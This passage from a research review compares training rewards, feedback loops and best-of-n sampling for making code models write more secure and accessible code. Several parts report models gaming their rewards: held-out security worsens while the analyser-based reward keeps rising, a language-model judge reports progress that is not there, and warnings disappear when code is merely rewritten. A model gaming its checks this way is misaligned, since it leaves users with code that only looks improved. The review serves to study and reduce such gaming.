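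SafeCoder has become the standard example of security training that makes models write less working code, and most but not all of the evidence supports this. When Yao and colleagues tested it on SafeSQL, the largest model's share of working programs fell from 65% to 47%, while its share of clean programs barely changed. The two smaller models also wrote fewer working programs, but so many more of their programs were clean that the share both working and clean rose from 20% to 33% and from 27% to 45%. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SafeCoder raised the older Code Llama's HumanEval+ score from 26% to 35%. Both teams were promoting competing methods. Kadam cites a separate study by Dai and colleagues, which found that many techniques for secure code more than halved the share of programs that both work and are secure.

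### Rewards that rise while the code gets no safer

Yao and colleagues used the same analyser to train and score their models, so a model could have improved its score by learning what the analyser overlooks. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* by scoring models with security tests that the training reward did not use.

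They also proposed FALCON, a reward based on attacking the running program. A model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile input, and the system records what the code does, such as which commands it runs and which files it accesses. The system then applies fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack. FALCON discards scripts that commit the violation themselves, for example by opening the secret file they are supposed to trick the program into opening.

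In each training run, half of the reward came from functional tests and half from security. The table gives the correct-and-secure rate on the held-out tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
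| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Training rewards kept rising for all of the models, but training the smaller model on REAL or SecCodePRM alone eventually made its held-out results worse even as the reward increased. Including functional tests ruled out empty programs but not this subtler form of gaming. Combining two rewards based only on reading the code didn't help, but adding attacks to either one did.

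Le and colleagues saw the same gap when they kept the model fixed and used the checks as feedback. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks, and each kind of check then guided its repairs, ending with round five:

| Feedback | Change in the share it rated secure | Change in the correct-and-secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
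| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | none |
| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL helped little but wasn't misleading. The language model acting as judge was worse in practice because it reported steady progress when there was none. Model-written tests have a similar weakness, because the model has to decide what the correct output is and can get it wrong.

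FALCON's advantage shrinks on larger programs. On SusVibes, where agents rebuild features in real projects, it raised the share of secure solutions by only 3 to 5 percentage points for the four models tested. GPT-5.4 went from 20% to 25%. Attack-based checks can penalise only the flaws that their attacks reach.

### Rewards for accessibility and current libraries

An accessibility checker can supply a reward just as a security analyser can. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters on 6,800 requests for web pages. Their reward starts at 2 and subtracts a penalty for each page element that axe-core flags:

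$$r = \max\left(0,\; 2-\sum_v w_v N_v\right),$$

where $N_v$ is the number of elements with a violation of severity $v$. The weight $w_v$ runs from 0.1 for minor violations to 0.4 for critical ones.

An empty page would score the full 2, because the formula doesn't require the page to do anything. Training also penalizes drifting too far from the original model, which seems to have been enough to prevent this. On 300 test requests, severity-weighted violations fell from 0.38 to 0.15 per page element. The published totals imply that the average page shrank only from about 47 elements to 43, so the improvement didn't come from writing almost nothing.

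Moderate accessibility violations fell by 80%, serious ones by 51% and critical ones by only 40%. There were just 40 critical violations across all the test pages to begin with, so removing them added little to the reward despite their higher weight. Axe-core supplied both the reward and the final score, so a button with an unhelpful name such as "x" would have counted as a success in both.

Much of this gain was possible without training. The untrained model reached 0.21 when a feedback loop that Suh and colleagues had proposed repeatedly prompted it to fix its page. But the loop takes extra computation for every page, which a trained model avoids by writing the better page on its first attempt.

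*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses accessibility as a multiplier instead. It trains a model to write small forms through which an agent asks users for missing details, such as which flight to book. For a form that renders properly, the reward is

$$r = 0.2+0.8\,Q\,A,$$

where $Q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1 and $A$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as more labels are defective. The defects are labels that aren't plain text, labels that are too long, and menus without a linked label. A perfect form in which every label has every defect earns 0.6 instead of 1. If $Q$ is 0, good labels add nothing, so the model can't make up for a useless form by labelling it well.

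The researchers added the label checks because bad labels stopped a simulated user from operating the forms. As in the earlier example of a test that looks for a button named "Log in", the forms needed correct labels to work. The published results cover measures such as task completion, the number of exchanges needed and waiting time, but not accessibility, so they don't show whether the forms became more accessible to people.

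Rewarding accessibility also doesn't remove the need for other rewards. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model only for passing interaction tests tended to produce minimal pages, while rewarding it only for appearance made pages look better without ensuring that they worked.

A reward against deprecated calls could be simpler than any of these. Python has a setting that turns deprecation warnings into errors. With it on, an ordinary test-based reward would penalise `utcnow` whenever a test runs that line. For libraries that issue no warning, developers could search programs for the old names, using a list like the one REPLACEAPI relies on. They would have to update the list and the installed libraries before each round of training, and the finished model would still not have been trained to avoid calls deprecated later.

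### Choosing among several programs

Developers who can't retrain a model can still improve the code it writes by asking for quality in the prompt, having the model plan first or criticise its own draft, or returning an analyser's warnings to it for repair. Many of these methods call the model several times, and studies often compare them with a single attempt, which gives the methods an unfair advantage. A fairer comparison uses the same number of calls to write independent programs and keeps the best one.

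Kadam made this comparison as part of the review of 628 studies. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ programs and a ranking rule based partly on an analyser's warnings selects one. Kadam tested ten techniques on four models with budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls. To avoid favouring the baseline, Kadam compared the results on measures that the ranking rule did not optimise, including code complexity, the verdicts of two language models, and the security benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench.

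Generating several solutions and keeping the best one (best-of-n) matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieval in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. Much of the reported benefit of these techniques therefore seems to come from the extra attempts. With a single call, asking for quality or a plan increased the number of maintainability warnings in all four models.

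Kadam then tested 66 prominent techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 did better at their main goal than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 clearly did worse. If all 66 were equal to best-of-n, one or two would still look better by chance with 95% intervals. A technique that failed on Gemma might help another model, but a developer would need evidence of that before taking on its complexity.

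Some prompts still help. Asking for good security practice substantially helped agents working in flawed repositories, and accessibility Skills reduced contrast failures, though they sometimes impaired function. Kadam's finding concerns whether a technique helps more than the same number of fresh attempts.

Best-of-n has its own limit, which follows from the filtering rule used earlier. In the tests by Le and colleagues, CodeQL missed about 66% of insecure cases and flagged 18% of secure ones. If half of a model's programs are secure and a developer picks at random from those without a warning, the chance of getting a secure one is

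$$\frac{0.5\times 0.82}{0.5\times 0.82+0.5\times 0.66}\approx 55\%.$$

Generating sixteen programs instead of four makes it more likely that at least one has no warning, but it doesn't raise the 55%. More attempts can make the chosen program worse if the ranking rule ranks tidy-looking wrong programs above correct ones. With two Gemma models, the programs that best-of-$n$ selected passed fewer hidden tests as $n$ grew.

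### Why an analyser's own count can mislead

In Kadam's tests, returning warnings to the model and fine-tuning it beat best-of-n on one kind of measure, the number of warnings from the analysers that those techniques used. A language model judge rated the code from the warning loop lower for all four models, and the loop cut one model's HumanEval+ score by 9.94 points. No technique clearly changed correctness on recent contests, so part of that loss may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models have probably seen in training.

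Language-model judges are also weak evidence. Kadam cites a study in which the judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. More importantly, security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests.

A warning can disappear because the programmer or model fixed the flaw, deleted the feature, or rewrote the line in a form that the analyser doesn't recognise. The result can also depend on which analyser is used. In one comparison that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs and CodeQL flagged 9% to 17% of them. In another, CodeQL found 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed.

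Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tested fine-tuning and three kinds of prompt on five models. They used ten unfinished programs, each written in four languages, and checked the results with CodeQL. Fine-tuning removed the most flaws. Every method eliminated SQL injection, but the study included only one scenario for it, so this doesn't mean that the problem is solved. Some repairs also introduced new weaknesses, especially when the model added faulty code to check or clean user input. CodeQL warnings can't establish whether the repaired programs still worked.

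Most studies would not detect such side effects. Only 70 of the 628 in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one targeted for improvement. Nearly three in ten of the techniques reported to improve their target came with no information about correctness.

### Where automatic checks work

Several defects already have checks that are good enough to use in training or before accepting code, as long as functional tests accompany them:

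| Defect | Automatic check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Attacks on the running program, or tracing input to the database command | Code that the attacks don't reach |
| Deprecated call | Warnings treated as errors, or a list of old names | Functions with no warning and no entry in the list |
| Unlabelled button or low contrast | Axe-core, run on every state of the page | Labels that make no sense |
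| Missing type annotation | MyPy | Types that are correct but unhelpful |
| Slow code | Processor instructions compared with a reference solution | Delays outside the processor, such as a slow network |

Whether a program counts as faster can depend heavily on how speed is measured. Kadam cites a study in which repeated runs of the same program varied by 12% in time but only 0.03% in the number of instructions executed. In about half of Kadam's own tests of efficiency techniques, running time improved but the instruction count did not.

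Other security checks need a rule that depends on the application, such as how many login attempts per minute to allow. Jahromi and colleagues found missing rate limits and poor input validation much harder to repair than SQL injection. Once a person has written the rule, though, a test can enforce it on every later version without anyone having to judge each program.

Judging accessibility depends more on meaning. A checker can find an error message, but deciding whether the message explains the error requires understanding it, as *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Calò and colleagues suggest having language models judge such cases and using their verdicts as a reward. Their judges found most of the faults planted in test pages, but the experiment by Le and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a judge.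 People with disabilities would still have to test the finished pages.

Maintainability is the hardest of these qualities to reduce to a count. In one study that Kadam reviews, scores from two standard maintainability formulas moved in opposite directions, and some programs with high scores stopped working correctly after a change in requirements. A more direct test is to ask for a change and check whether the program still works, as SlopCodeBench does over many steps. This can reveal code that is hard to extend, but it may miss code that a human maintainer would struggle to read, because an agent may still manage to extend it.
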